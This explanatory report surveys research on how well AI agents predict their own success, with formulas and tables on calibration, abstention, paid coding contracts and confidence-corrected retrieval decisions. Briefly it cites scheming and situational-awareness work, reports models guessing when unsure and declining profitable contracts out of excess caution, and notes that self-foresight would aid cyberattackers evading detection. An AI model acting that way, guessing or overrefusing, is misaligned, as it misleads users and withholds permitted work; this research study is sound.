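# Metacognitive Calibration and the Performance of AI Agents

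## What it means for an agent to know its limits, and how that could help

Metacognitive calibration is the agreement between a system's confidence that it will succeed at a task and how often it succeeds. A system that estimates a 70% chance of success on each of a hundred tasks and finishes about seventy of them is calibrated on those tasks. Here, the system is an AI agent, a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a web browser or a code interpreter, and reading the results. The model runs inside ordinary software called the harness, which supplies its prompts and tools and determines when a run stops. The full record of one attempt is called a trajectory.

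Knowing its limits matters more for an agent than for a chatbot because fewer people are watching. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. Such an agent can be a useful assistant when a person reviews its output, but may be unacceptable when it runs alone.

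### The claim and the contrary view

This report examines the claim that agents do better at long autonomous work when they can accurately judge what they are able to do. If the claim is right, such agents would finish more, or break less, by enough to justify the effort of making those judgments. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states a strong version, that an agent carrying out a multi-step task must know what it does not know, when to verify something, how much effort the task will take and when the task is finished. In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) argue that self-knowledge would also improve safety, because well-calibrated confidence would let AI systems target the most likely risks and a suitable self-model would help a system anticipate its failures. They base this argument on an analogy with human wisdom rather than on trials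 of agents.

Writers worried about dangerous AI arrived at a similar idea. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, suggests that useful systems are likely to be able to plan and to have a basic understanding of what is going on. His later report, *Scheming AIs* (2023), extends this to self-understanding. A robot butler, for example, would have to understand its own capabilities to judge which tasks it can do, and he thinks much the same holds for an assistant that works on a person's computer. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that models would earn higher reward on many training tasks by using information about themselves, so training may produce this habit even if no one intends it. These works all concern situational awareness, a model's grasp of what it is and where it is, which is much broader than a correct estimate of its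 chance of success on the next task.

Carlsmith also raises doubts, writing in the later report that situational awareness is less clearly necessary for coding. In the earlier report, he warns that arguments of the form "humans do this task with that capability, so machines will need it" have a poor record. Self-driving cars, for example, manage with little of the broad understanding of events that one might have expected driving to require.

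The contrary view is that competence can grow without self-knowledge. *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* (2026) opposes a version of it called the "capability-first view", in which developers pursue task performance and treat monitoring uncertainty as an extra. Some evidence favours that view. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks: GAIA, which consists of assistant tasks that require browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Accuracy rose substantially over the period, and average confidence moved closer to actual success rates. The models' ability to tell their successes from their failures improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models.

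Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, reports that current frontier models also estimate their own capabilities badly, and that recent versions estimate them too low. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 and the same company's lower-tier Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar scores on an index of general capability. These are quick results about how models estimate their overall capability. A model could get that wrong and still correctly rank upcoming tasks by difficulty.

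Rabanser and colleagues accept that capability makes an agent's knowledge of its limits redundant at 100% accuracy, where the agent can express certainty every time and be right, but they call this point practically vacuous below that. Two agents with the same success rate can differ a great deal if one always fails on the same recognisable kind of task, which a supervisor can send elsewhere, while the other fails on a different set each run.

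A narrower objection accepts that something has to track the agent's limits but denies that it has to be the agent. In *MIRROR*, a benchmark of self-knowledge in language models, Wang (2026) concludes that the way to make autonomous systems safer is external control, not better self-knowledge. Understanding this claim requires some psychology.

### Monitoring and control

*Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) credits John Flavell (1979) and Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens (1990) with the distinction between monitoring one's own knowledge and controlling what one does next. A student who senses that chapter three has not sunk in is monitoring, and rereading it in response is control. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) describe the two as a loop. They note that when monitoring is inaccurate, students prepare badly. Those who do poorly often overestimate themselves and prepare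 too little, while underconfident students spend effort in the wrong places.

For an agent, monitoring might mean estimating that a software patch has a 40% chance of working, and control might mean deciding to run more tests before submitting it. Saying that an agent "knows" its limits means only that a usable estimate of its chances of success exists and can affect what it does, which doesn't require consciousness.

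An agent can have information about its limits and still fail to act on it. Wang measured 16 models on questions from eight domains and marked as weak, for each model, the domains where it scored below its own median. The models then worked on tasks with two parts that called for different skills. Without any information about themselves, they attempted and got wrong 60% of the parts in their weak domains. Showing them their scores made no significant difference. When outside software used the scores to control where each part was sent, the rate fell to 14.3%.

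Some of that fall comes from the study's design. Wang does not count a declined or delegated part as a failure, so a router that keeps a model away from its weak subjects will produce few confident failures there, regardless of how much useful work gets done. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. These limitations make it harder to explain why the scores failed to change behaviour, which is evidence against assuming that better monitoring automatically brings better control. Still, the router used accurate information about the model's limits, so Wang's result supports keeping that information and putting it in the harness.

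### Calibration, discrimination and the scores for them

Researchers judge monitoring by two properties. Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency: of all the attempts to which an agent gives confidence *p*, a share *p* should succeed. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). An analyst sorts the attempts into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and actual success rate, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

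ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |success rate in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of attempts in bin b, N is the total number of attempts, and a score of zero is perfect. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that the choice of bins affects the result enough to change which method scores better.

Discrimination, which psychologists call sensitivity, is how well an agent's confidence separates successful attempts from failed ones, regardless of how high that confidence is on average. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language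 Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) shows that GPT-3.5, an older model, had an AUROC of 0.778 on multiple-choice questions, so it ranked its answers moderately well even though its confidence was well above its accuracy.

The Brier score combines both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability *c* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (c_i − y_i)²

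The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true estimate. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

A perfectly calibrated forecast can still be useless for making decisions. Lin and colleagues give the example of a constant forecast. If it rains on three days in ten and a forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain every morning, the forecast is exactly right over the years, but nobody can use it to decide when to carry an umbrella. Similarly, an agent that succeeds on 66% of its tasks and says "66%" before each one has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5. Better calibration in newer models is therefore, on its own, weak evidence of self-knowledge. An agent that says "90%" before every task becomes calibrated when its success rate reaches 90%, without learning anything about which tasks it will fail.

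### When acting is worth it

What an agent should do with its confidence depends on the stakes. Let success bring a gain B and failure a loss L, and let declining the task bring zero. With a chance *p* of success, acting has the expected value

pB − (1 − p)L

which is above zero exactly when p(B + L) > L. So the agent should act only if

p > L / (B + L)

If the loss from a failure equals the gain from a success, the threshold is 0.5. If the loss is three times the gain (B = 1, L = 3), the threshold is 0.75. Lin and colleagues trace this kind of thresholding to a rule for rejecting uncertain cases that C. K. Chow published in 1970.

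Now take 100 tasks at those stakes. The agent has a 0.9 chance of success on 60 of them and a 0.3 chance on the other 40, so it can expect 54 successes from the easier group and 12 from the harder one, a total of 66. Attempting every task therefore earns 66 and loses 3 × 34 = 102, for a net of −36. If the agent estimates a 0.66 chance of success for every task, each estimate falls below the threshold, so it declines them all and nets 0. If it can tell the groups apart, it attempts only the easier 60, where 54 successes and 6 failures net 54 − 18 = +36.

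| Confidence on the 60 easier tasks | Confidence on the 40 harder tasks | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Tasks attempted | Expected net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 100 | −36 |
| 0.66 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.14 | 60 | +36 |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 100 | −36 |

The agent in the bottom row separates the groups as well as the one above it, but both its numbers are too high, so it attempts everything and loses 36. Its Brier score is worse than that of the constant forecast. A harness with some past results can easily correct this by learning that "0.80" from this agent means 0.30, which returns the net to +36. The constant forecast can't be fixed this way because it gives every task the same number. Discrimination is scarcer than calibration, so the flat results on GAIA are more troubling than ordinary overconfidence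 would be.

Whether an agent gains by telling the groups apart also depends on the stakes. With B fixed at 1, the threshold lies between 0.3 and 0.9 only when L is between about 0.43 and 9. If L is below that range, the agent should attempt everything, and if L is above it, the agent should attempt nothing, so distinguishing the groups doesn't help in either case. A benchmark that gives zero for both failures and refusals has L = 0, so an agent that declines hopeless tasks can at best tie with one that attempts them all.

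The rule is also a simplification because, as Lin and colleagues point out, two runs with the same risk of failure can call for different responses. Opening the wrong file is easy to undo, but sending an email to the wrong person is not. The decision to step in during a run should depend on the expected benefit of doing so now compared with carrying on, and the probability of failure is one factor in that comparison.

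### Why length raises the stakes

Small error rates compound over many steps. If each of 100 steps succeeds 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the task, the chance of finishing is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, it is about 90%. Lin and colleagues write reliability as a product of terms (1 − λ), where λ is the chance that a step fails given that every earlier step succeeded. If λ is constant over T steps, reliability is (1 − λ)^T, which shrinks exponentially as T grows.

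The 37% figure depends heavily on the assumption that no mistake can be repaired, whereas real agents retry failed tool calls and revise plans. If an agent noticed and repaired half of its mistakes, the effective error rate in the example would drop from 1% to 0.5%, and the chance of finishing would rise from 37% to about 61%. This is the best argument for self-knowledge in long tasks, since a modest ability to notice errors greatly raises the chance of finishing. A harness can also lower the error rate by running each step several times and taking a vote.

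Multiplying an agent's confidence at each step does not, in general, give the probability that the whole task will succeed, because the steps may depend on each other. Lin and colleagues imagine two steps that both succeed if the same fair coin lands heads. Each has a 50% chance of success, so the product is 25%, but the chance that both succeed is 50%. If one step succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the product is still 25%, but the two steps cannot both succeed. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, the researchers found that a step was more likely to succeed when the steps before it had succeeded, and that the product of the steps' success rates understated how often the agents stayed on track.

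An agent on a long job therefore needs an estimate for the whole trajectory, revised as it goes, which seems difficult. Lin and colleagues tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. The models were also overconfident late in the runs, but averaging over all steps hid this.

### Four uses for the judgment

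An agent that doubts it will succeed can abstain by declining the task or stopping partway, check its work before delivering it, call a tool such as a search engine instead of relying on memory, or ask a person. Which of these helps depends on the source of the doubt, which a single confidence number doesn't identify. Lin and colleagues match each source to a response: an ambiguous request calls for a question to the user, a missing fact for a search or a handover, and an unreliable tool for verification or a repeated query.

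Checking, tool use and asking share a simple economy. Suppose some form of help costs *c* and turns a would-be failure into a success with probability *d*, without ever spoiling a success. It is worth buying when

(1 − p) × d × (B + L) > c

With c = 0.5 and d = 0.9 in the earlier example, help on an easier task is worth 0.36, which is less than c. On a harder task it is worth 2.52, which raises the expected value of an attempt from −1.8 to +0.22 after subtracting c. An agent that gets help only on the harder tasks has an expected total of +44.8 over the hundred tasks, compared with +36 for the agent that declines the harder ones.

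But an agent with no self-knowledge, which uses help every time, still nets +36.4, so most of the benefit came from the help and little from knowing when to use it. The gap between this agent and one that knows its limits widens as the deduction for using help grows, and narrows as it shrinks. If researchers test self-knowledge without comparing against an agent that gets the same help on every task, they can credit the agent's judgment with gains that came from the tool.

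### Three places where the judgment can sit

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate is for the harness to ask the model for a probability. This works with any model and takes almost no extra computation. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three such prompting methods and found that stated confidence exceeded the success rate in all of them, possibly because a model asked to rate an action it has already chosen tends to justify it. The numbers were still useful for ranking, but they had to be recalibrated against results before they could be used as probabilities. Developers can also train a model to state more accurate probabilities.

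A second place to look for signs of likely success is inside the model. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to estimate the likelihood of success from the model's internal activations. Lin and colleagues cite work in which small probes separated questions that nobody could answer from questions that a larger model could, a difference that the model's output alone did not reveal. Steyvers and Peters report that the probabilities a model assigns to its possible next words usually separate right answers from wrong ones better than its stated confidence does. A model's internal signals may therefore be a better guide to its likely success than the confidence it expresses. However, probes need access to the activations, which companies that sell a model as a service seldom expose.

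The judgment can also come from a calibrator, a separate program that predicts success from the agent's record. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes one that reads the whole trajectory, including how uncertain the model's early steps were and how its confidence changed. A version trained on a mix of datasets had the lowest calibration error on GAIA, which was not in the mix. Training such a program requires finished trajectories with known outcomes, and each one takes a full agent run and someone to judge whether it succeeded.

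## Turning down tasks it would fail: the work-contract experiment

The simplest thing an agent can do with self-knowledge is decline work it would get wrong. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested this in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* by offering language models small paid coding jobs with a fine for failure. They also collected the models' forecasts of success before short tasks and during longer ones. Most earlier research asked models how sure they were of an answer they had already given. An agent deciding whether to start a job has no answer to inspect yet, so Barkan and colleagues asked for forecasts in advance.

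### Forecasts before short tasks

The short tasks came from BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python problems that each require writing one function, which automated tests check. The researchers showed each problem to models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families and asked them to estimate their chance of solving it in a single attempt, warning that a wrong "yes" would have very serious consequences. The models attempted the problems in separate runs. The researchers turned off extended reasoning, the hidden working that some models produce before they reply, so that a model could not solve the problem there before giving its estimate.

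Every model overestimated its success rate, though most ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance. More capable Llama and GPT models were no less overconfident and had no better AUROC than weaker ones. Claude models improved on both measures as they became more capable, but most still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

A low AUROC may partly reflect the tasks. Barkan, Black and Sourbut point out in their companion post, *Do LLMs know what they’re capable of?* (2025), that easy and hard BigCodeBench problems may look alike, and nobody has measured how well human programmers would tell them apart. Cash and others did test people on trivia and the interpretation of drawings, and the models' forecasts were typically at least as accurate as the human ones.

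### Nine contracts in a row

In the contract experiment, the model played a software contractor whose goal was to maximise profit. Each contract described a BigCodeBench problem and paid $1 if the code passed every test, but cost $1 if it failed any. The model gave a forecast and accepted or declined the contract. If it accepted, it wrote the code and was shown the result and its running total. If it declined, it wasn't told whether it would have succeeded. The model could still see earlier contracts, and its instructions were to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

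The researchers drew the problems from two pools, 271 that every tested model had solved and 193 that every tested model had failed. A run of nine contracts, each solvable or unsolvable, has 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns, and each model worked through all of them once. Exactly half the contracts at each position were therefore solvable, and earlier contracts gave no clue about the next one. Any difference in a model's behavior between the first and ninth contracts came from its experience in between, not a change in the mix of contracts. GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the researchers had built the pools, so they replaced any problem that no longer fit its pool when testing these two models.

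Because the same problems were solvable or unsolvable for every model, a contractor could earn money by estimating how hard a problem is for language models in general, without using any information specific to itself. A separate program that rates difficulty might have worked too.

### Where the profit came from

Let *a* be the share of solvable tasks that a model accepts and *u* the share of unsolvable tasks that it accepts. Half the contracts are solvable and earn $1 if accepted, and the other half lose $1 if accepted, so the expected profit per contract is

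0.5 × a × $1 − 0.5 × u × $1 = $0.50 × (a − u)

| Policy | Solvable tasks accepted | Unsolvable tasks accepted | All contracts accepted | Expected profit per contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | $0 |
| Decline everything | 0% | 0% | 0% | $0 |
| Accept half at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | $0 |
| Accept only the higher of two forecasts | 65% | 35% | 50% | $0.15 |
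| Perfect foresight | 100% | 0% | 50% | $0.50 |

Turning down contracts helps a model only if it would have failed most of the ones it turns down. The random policy shows that caution alone has no benefit.

The $0.15 figure comes from a hypothetical agent that forecasts a 90% chance of success on 65% of the solvable tasks and 35% of the unsolvable ones, and 70% on all the others. Its AUROC is 0.65 whatever cut-off it uses to accept contracts. If it accepts every contract with a forecast above 50%, it takes them all and earns nothing. If it accepts only those at 90%, it earns $0.15 per contract.

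The real models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted far fewer contracts as its failures accumulated, and only about half by the fifth. Its profit rose although its AUROC did not improve. GPT 4.1 accepted contracts at almost the same rate throughout and earned roughly nothing, even though its AUROC rose slightly. Among the other models, the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 had the big increases in profit, although their AUROC barely rose. More capable models tended to learn more from experience, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

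An earlier abstract of *Do LLMs Know What They Are Capable Of?* attributed these gains to increasing risk aversion. The full paper explains them slightly differently, saying that the models were already cautious and that a modest drop in their forecasts of success led them to decline many contracts they would otherwise have accepted. All the models remained somewhat overconfident, still predicting success on more than half the contracts after failing about half of those they had seen.

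The companion post allows a rough estimate of how much overconfidence reduced GPT-4.1's earnings, because there the researchers applied the cut-off themselves instead of letting the model decide. Taking the model's forecasts at face value meant accepting every contract, failing half and earning nothing. When the researchers chose the cut-off that worked best given the model's real results, the same forecasts earned about $0.10 per contract. Perfect foresight would have earned $0.50. Correcting the overconfidence was therefore worth about $0.10 per contract, and the other $0.40 was out of reach because GPT-4.1 could not distinguish well enough between tasks it would complete and tasks it would fail. The $0.10 estimate may be slightly high, since the researchers picked the cut-off using the same results they scored it on.

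A harness with a record of past results could have set the better cut-off for GPT-4.1, but the ranking of tasks would still have come from the model.

### Decisions that followed the forecasts

A contractor can lose money because its forecasts are wrong or because it makes poor choices given its forecasts. Poor choices are a real possibility, since models kept attempting tasks in their weak subjects after Wang showed them their own scores. Barkan and colleagues therefore checked whether each model's choices fitted the probabilities it had just given.

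They grouped the contracts by how much profit the model had made so far and looked, in each group, for the cut-off that best separated the contracts it accepted from those it declined. The cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all decisions. From them, the researchers worked out how much each model seemed to value money. If a model with wealth *w* is indifferent about a contract when its forecast is *p*, then

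p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

where *u* is the value of a given amount of wealth. Suppose a model that has made no money yet accepts only above 80%. Setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 gives u(−1) = −4, so the model acts as if losing a dollar were four times as bad as gaining one is good. Every model turned out to be risk averse, which means it declined some contracts that its own forecasts marked as profitable on average. "Rational" here means consistent with some such set of values. A model that followed its instructions to maximise profit, and believed its forecasts, would have accepted everything above 50%.

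If choices follow forecasts, better forecasts should lead to better choices, which is the best reason to treat the experiment as evidence that miscalibration costs money. The agents' caution hid some of the damage, because requiring a high forecast before accepting a task partly offsets inflated forecasts.

However, some of the evidence for rationality is weaker than it looks. A model that accepts nearly everything will fit a very low cut-off almost perfectly, whatever drives its decisions, so the check is more informative for Sonnet 3.5 than for GPT 4.1. The researchers also treat the rise of each model's *u* with wealth as a sign of rationality, but the equation guarantees this rise for any cut-off between 0 and 1. And since the models gave the forecast and the decision in one line, the decision may have followed the forecast only because the forecast was already written. An agent that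 isn't asked for a forecast might behave differently.

### Forecasts during longer tasks

Ten models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, also worked on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that an agent resolves by running commands and editing files. Each agent had up to 70 tool calls per issue. After each call it estimated its chance of eventually resolving the issue, and after submitting it gave a final estimate. The researchers told each agent that they were grading the accuracy of its estimates, not its success on the tasks.

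Most models' forecasts did not improve as the agents became familiar with each task, though the researchers had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. Four of the ten models had a significantly higher AUROC after submitting than after their first step.

The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early in a run and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would later solve, which opened a gap between those tasks and the ones they would fail. But their confidence also rose slowly on the tasks they would fail, until the gap closed. AUROC recovered for several of these models when they were asked to reflect on their submitted work. For most OpenAI models, AUROC rose steadily.

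This affects whether an agent can save effort by abandoning a doomed run. A Sonnet model's estimate would have been most useful in the early steps and misleading later, when most of the work was already done. Barkan and colleagues did not let the agents quit based on their forecasts, so the experiment does not measure the value of stopping. Later researchers have also asked coding agents for forecasts on harder tasks.

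### How far the result carries

Each task in the contract experiment was to write a single function in one go, and attempting it was free. A long task uses time and computation even if the agent succeeds, and declining it would save both. Self-knowledge might therefore be worth more on long tasks, but agents would also have to predict much further ahead.

Turning off reasoning is a more serious limitation, since models might choose better if they could think first. The SWE-bench results give some reason to doubt this, because the two models from each company that ran with reasoning on were no better at forecasting than the others, and sometimes worse. But those models were not choosing contracts, and Barkan and colleagues suggest repeating the contract experiment with longer tasks, where reasoning can stay on.

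The models are also old; the newest, GPT 5.1 and Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. More capable models will fail fewer of these tasks, which changes the value of foresight. If a share *f* of the contracts is solvable, accepting everything earns 2*f* − 1 dollars per contract and perfect foresight earns *f*, so foresight adds 1 − *f*. That gain falls from 50 cents at *f* = 0.5 to 5 cents at *f* = 0.95. When *f* is below one half, declining everything is better than accepting everything, so foresight adds *f*. Foresight is therefore worth most at an even split. In the companion post, models beat chance only within a fairly narrow range of *f* around the middle, even with the best possible cut-off.

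Foresight is worth more when penalties are higher. If a failure costs *L* dollars instead of one, foresight adds L × (1 − f) dollars over accepting everything, so at f = 0.95 and a $9 penalty it is worth 45 cents again. A very capable agent therefore has reason to turn down work mainly when its rare failures are expensive. Barkan and colleagues note that a failed step in a cyberattack can lead to detection, so an agent that can foresee its failures would also be more useful to an attacker.

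### Paying for wrong answers

Models may be overconfident about which contracts they can complete because of how developers grade them. Most benchmarks give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this teaches models to guess when they are unsure. The paper recommends changing how the main benchmarks are scored, because adding a few tests for made-up answers would have too little effect while so many other tests reward guessing.

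*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, details the remedy, which is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in each question. The model can then apply the threshold rule and answer only if it is confident enough given that penalty.

The researchers tried this with four models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They also tested a simple method of abstaining, in which the model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. The scores below subtract one point for each wrong answer, except for accuracy, which has no penalty. The models ran on default settings, so the scores don't compare companies fairly.

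| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Score, penalty not stated | Same, with check | Score, penalty stated | Same, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Subtracting the penalised score from accuracy gives the share of wrong answers. For GPT-5 without a stated penalty, the check cut wrong answers from 44% of questions to 14% and right answers from 49% to 42%. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, but it would lower the model's score by seven points on a leaderboard that counts only accuracy. The check also requires two answers and a comparison instead of a single answer.

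Stating the penalty helped every model even without the check, so the models could adjust to the stakes somewhat, but they did not adjust enough. When Kalai and colleagues raised the penalty to three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check and would have done better by refusing every question. The contractors in Barkan and colleagues' experiment also accepted too many contracts, even though they knew the penalty for failure.

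### Questions that nobody can answer

A model should decline to answer some questions however capable it is, because they rest on a false premise, leave out essential details or have no known answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of such questions. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and additional training in reasoning made models worse at it, by 24% on average. They got worse even in mathematics and science, the subjects on which reasoning models are trained most.

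This weakens the hope that models gain self-knowledge as they become more capable, but it's indirect evidence about agents. Recognising that a question has no answer is a different skill from predicting that one's own attempt will fail, and AbstentionBench doesn't measure what a refusal saves.

The failure may lie in control more than in monitoring. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models carry internal signs of whether a problem is solvable but often don't abstain when it isn't. That seems to conflict with the contract experiment, where decisions followed forecasts closely. One possible explanation is that Barkan and colleagues asked for a forecast and let the model decline every time, whereas a model asked an ordinary question gets no such prompt. If so, a harness could improve decisions with little extra effort by asking the model before each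 task whether it will succeed.

Training might improve the forecasts themselves, but what it has taught so far is limited. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open-weight models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a multiple-choice question right. The models' confidence tracked their accuracy on questions close to the training data, but on other subjects it tracked consistency, meaning how strongly a model favours one answer over the alternatives. The models learned to track consistency early in training, and this ability carried over to new datasets. They learned to track accuracy later, and only on questions close to the training data.

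Consistency is a useful signal when a model's mistakes vary between attempts, but it doesn't reveal a mistake the model makes every time. The two-answer check in SimpleQA has the same limitation, and a consistency check would also miss the fault if a contractor wrote the same faulty function on every attempt.

### Newer models that underestimate themselves

All the contractors overestimated themselves, but more recent models may underestimate themselves. In Variengien's December 2026 test, current models estimated their position on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI describes as combining many benchmarks into a single scale. They placed themselves too low. Without being told, they also could not identify their own version or whether they belonged to their maker's larger or smaller line.

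Variengien then gave the models web access and let them write and run code to test their own abilities, but they barely revised their estimates. Most of the revision came from working out when their training data ended and assuming they were released later. Variengien suspects that models judge their abilities by what they have read about earlier models rather than by their own long practice on hard tasks. That would explain why they underestimate themselves, since the models described in the training data are weaker than the one being trained on it.

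The bias on a general index may not carry over to forecasts for particular tasks, but if it does, it would cost a contractor as much as overconfidence did. If the invented agent's two forecasts were lowered from 90% and 70% to 45% and 25%, its AUROC would still be 0.65, but with a cut-off of 50% it would decline every contract and earn nothing.

Underconfidence would also be harder for a model to correct. Sonnet 3.5 learned that it was overconfident by accepting contracts and failing them. A model that declines every contract gets no results to learn from, so it would need outside correction, such as a harness that occasionally assigns it a task it has declined. A harness that still lowered the model's forecasts of success because 2025 models were overconfident would make the underconfidence worse.

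## Giving an agent an accurate estimate of what it knows: Calibrate-Then-Act

When an agent's forecasts are wrong in a consistent way, its harness can correct them and give the agent the corrected figures before it acts. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested whether this leads to better decisions. Its agents chose between acting on what they already knew and accepting a penalty to find out more. Unlike the contractors in Barkan and colleagues' study, they could not decline a task.

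### Paying to look before committing

In each of the paper's three tasks, the agent can explore, for example by running a search or a test, or commit to an answer, which ends the task. Every exploratory step multiplies the final reward by a discount factor between 0 and 1:

reward = correctness × (discount for step 1) × (discount for step 2) × …

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a discount factor of 0.5, a right answer earns 1 if the agent gives it immediately, 0.5 after one exploratory step and 0.25 after two. With a lower factor, each step removes a larger share of the reward. A wrong answer earns 0 no matter how much the agent explored first.

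The agent in all three tasks was Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. It ran with extended reasoning on, except in some comparison runs.

### Correcting the model's confidence

In the question-answering task, the agent receives a factual question from the PopQA dataset and can answer from memory or retrieve a document first. The researchers drew a discount factor between 0.1 and 0.65 for each question, so searching always reduced the reward by at least 35%.

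The right choice depends on how likely the model is to answer correctly unaided and how likely it is to do so after reading the document. Ding and colleagues measured the probability of success with the document on a validation set and used that one figure for every question. To estimate the probability of success without it, they asked the model how confident it was. Its stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.618. The model got 22.6% of questions right without retrieval, so if it was overconfident at every level, its average stated confidence was around 84%.

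To correct these numbers, the researchers used isotonic regression, which learns from past results what each level of stated confidence is really worth. It fits the curve that lies closest to the actual outcomes, on the condition that a higher stated confidence never gets a lower corrected value. Where a more confident group of answers did worse than a less confident one, the method merges the two groups and gives both their joint success rate. Here is an invented example with four groups of equal size:

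| Stated confidence | Share actually right | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5% | 5% |
| 80% | 20% | 15% |
| 90% | 10% | 15% |
| 100% | 55% | 55% |

The real correction cut the calibration error to 0.029, but a low calibration error doesn't by itself show that the model's confidence separates questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. Isotonic regression can merge neighbouring groups but never reverses their order, so the corrected numbers can separate these questions only if the model's stated confidence already did so to some extent.

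### When a search is worth it

A direct answer earns, on average, the probability that the model is right unaided. Retrieving first earns the probability that it is right afterwards, multiplied by the discount. The best policy is therefore to retrieve when

p(right after retrieval) × discount ≥ p(right unaided)

Suppose the model is right 60% of the time after retrieval and the discount factor is 0.5, so retrieving is worth 0.30. If the model states 90% confidence in its answer, the table corrects this to 15%, and the agent should retrieve because 0.30 is more than 0.15. If the model states 100%, the corrected value is 55%, and the agent should answer directly.

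An agent that trusted its own 90% confidence would answer the first question directly, expecting 0.90 but earning 0.15 on average, half of what retrieval would have earned. It would make the same mistake on the three-quarters of questions in the example where it stated less than 100%. Retrieval is worth at most 0.39, at the mildest discount of 0.65, and the model never states a confidence below 70%, so an agent that followed the rule with uncorrected numbers would never search.

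### What the estimate earned

Ding and colleagues put the corrected estimate in the agent's prompt and left the decision to the agent. The agent without the estimate still received the discount factor and the accuracy after retrieval.

| Policy | Questions with retrieval | Accuracy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0% | 0.226 | 0.226 |
| Always retrieve | 100% | 0.578 | 0.213 |
| Agent, reasoning off | 97.7% | 0.619 | 0.244 |
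| Agent, reasoning on | 61.4% | 0.501 | 0.283 |
| Agent, reasoning on, with the estimate | 65.3% | 0.512 | 0.293 |

Accuracy more than doubles when the agent always retrieves, but it earns less than if it never retrieved, because searching discounts the reward so heavily. With reasoning on, the agent without the estimate tended to answer if a plausible candidate came to mind and to search otherwise, and the size of the discount had little effect on its choice. With the estimate, it searched much more often when the discount was small and less often when it was large.

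The estimate raised the reward by 0.010, or 3.5%. The paper gives significance tests for the file-reading task but not for this one.

By a rough calculation, a harness that used only the average accuracies with and without retrieval would search whenever the discount factor was above about 0.39 (0.226 / 0.578). Over discount factors spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.65, it would earn about 0.26 or 0.27, depending on which measured accuracy after retrieval it used. An agent that could predict perfectly whether its unaided answer would be right would earn about 0.4, if retrieval worked equally well on questions it could and couldn't answer unaided. The plain agent's 0.283 is already higher than the harness's result, which suggests that the agent has some knowledge of which questions it can answer, although reasoning may also have improved its answers. The correction still left most of the possible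 gain unrealized.

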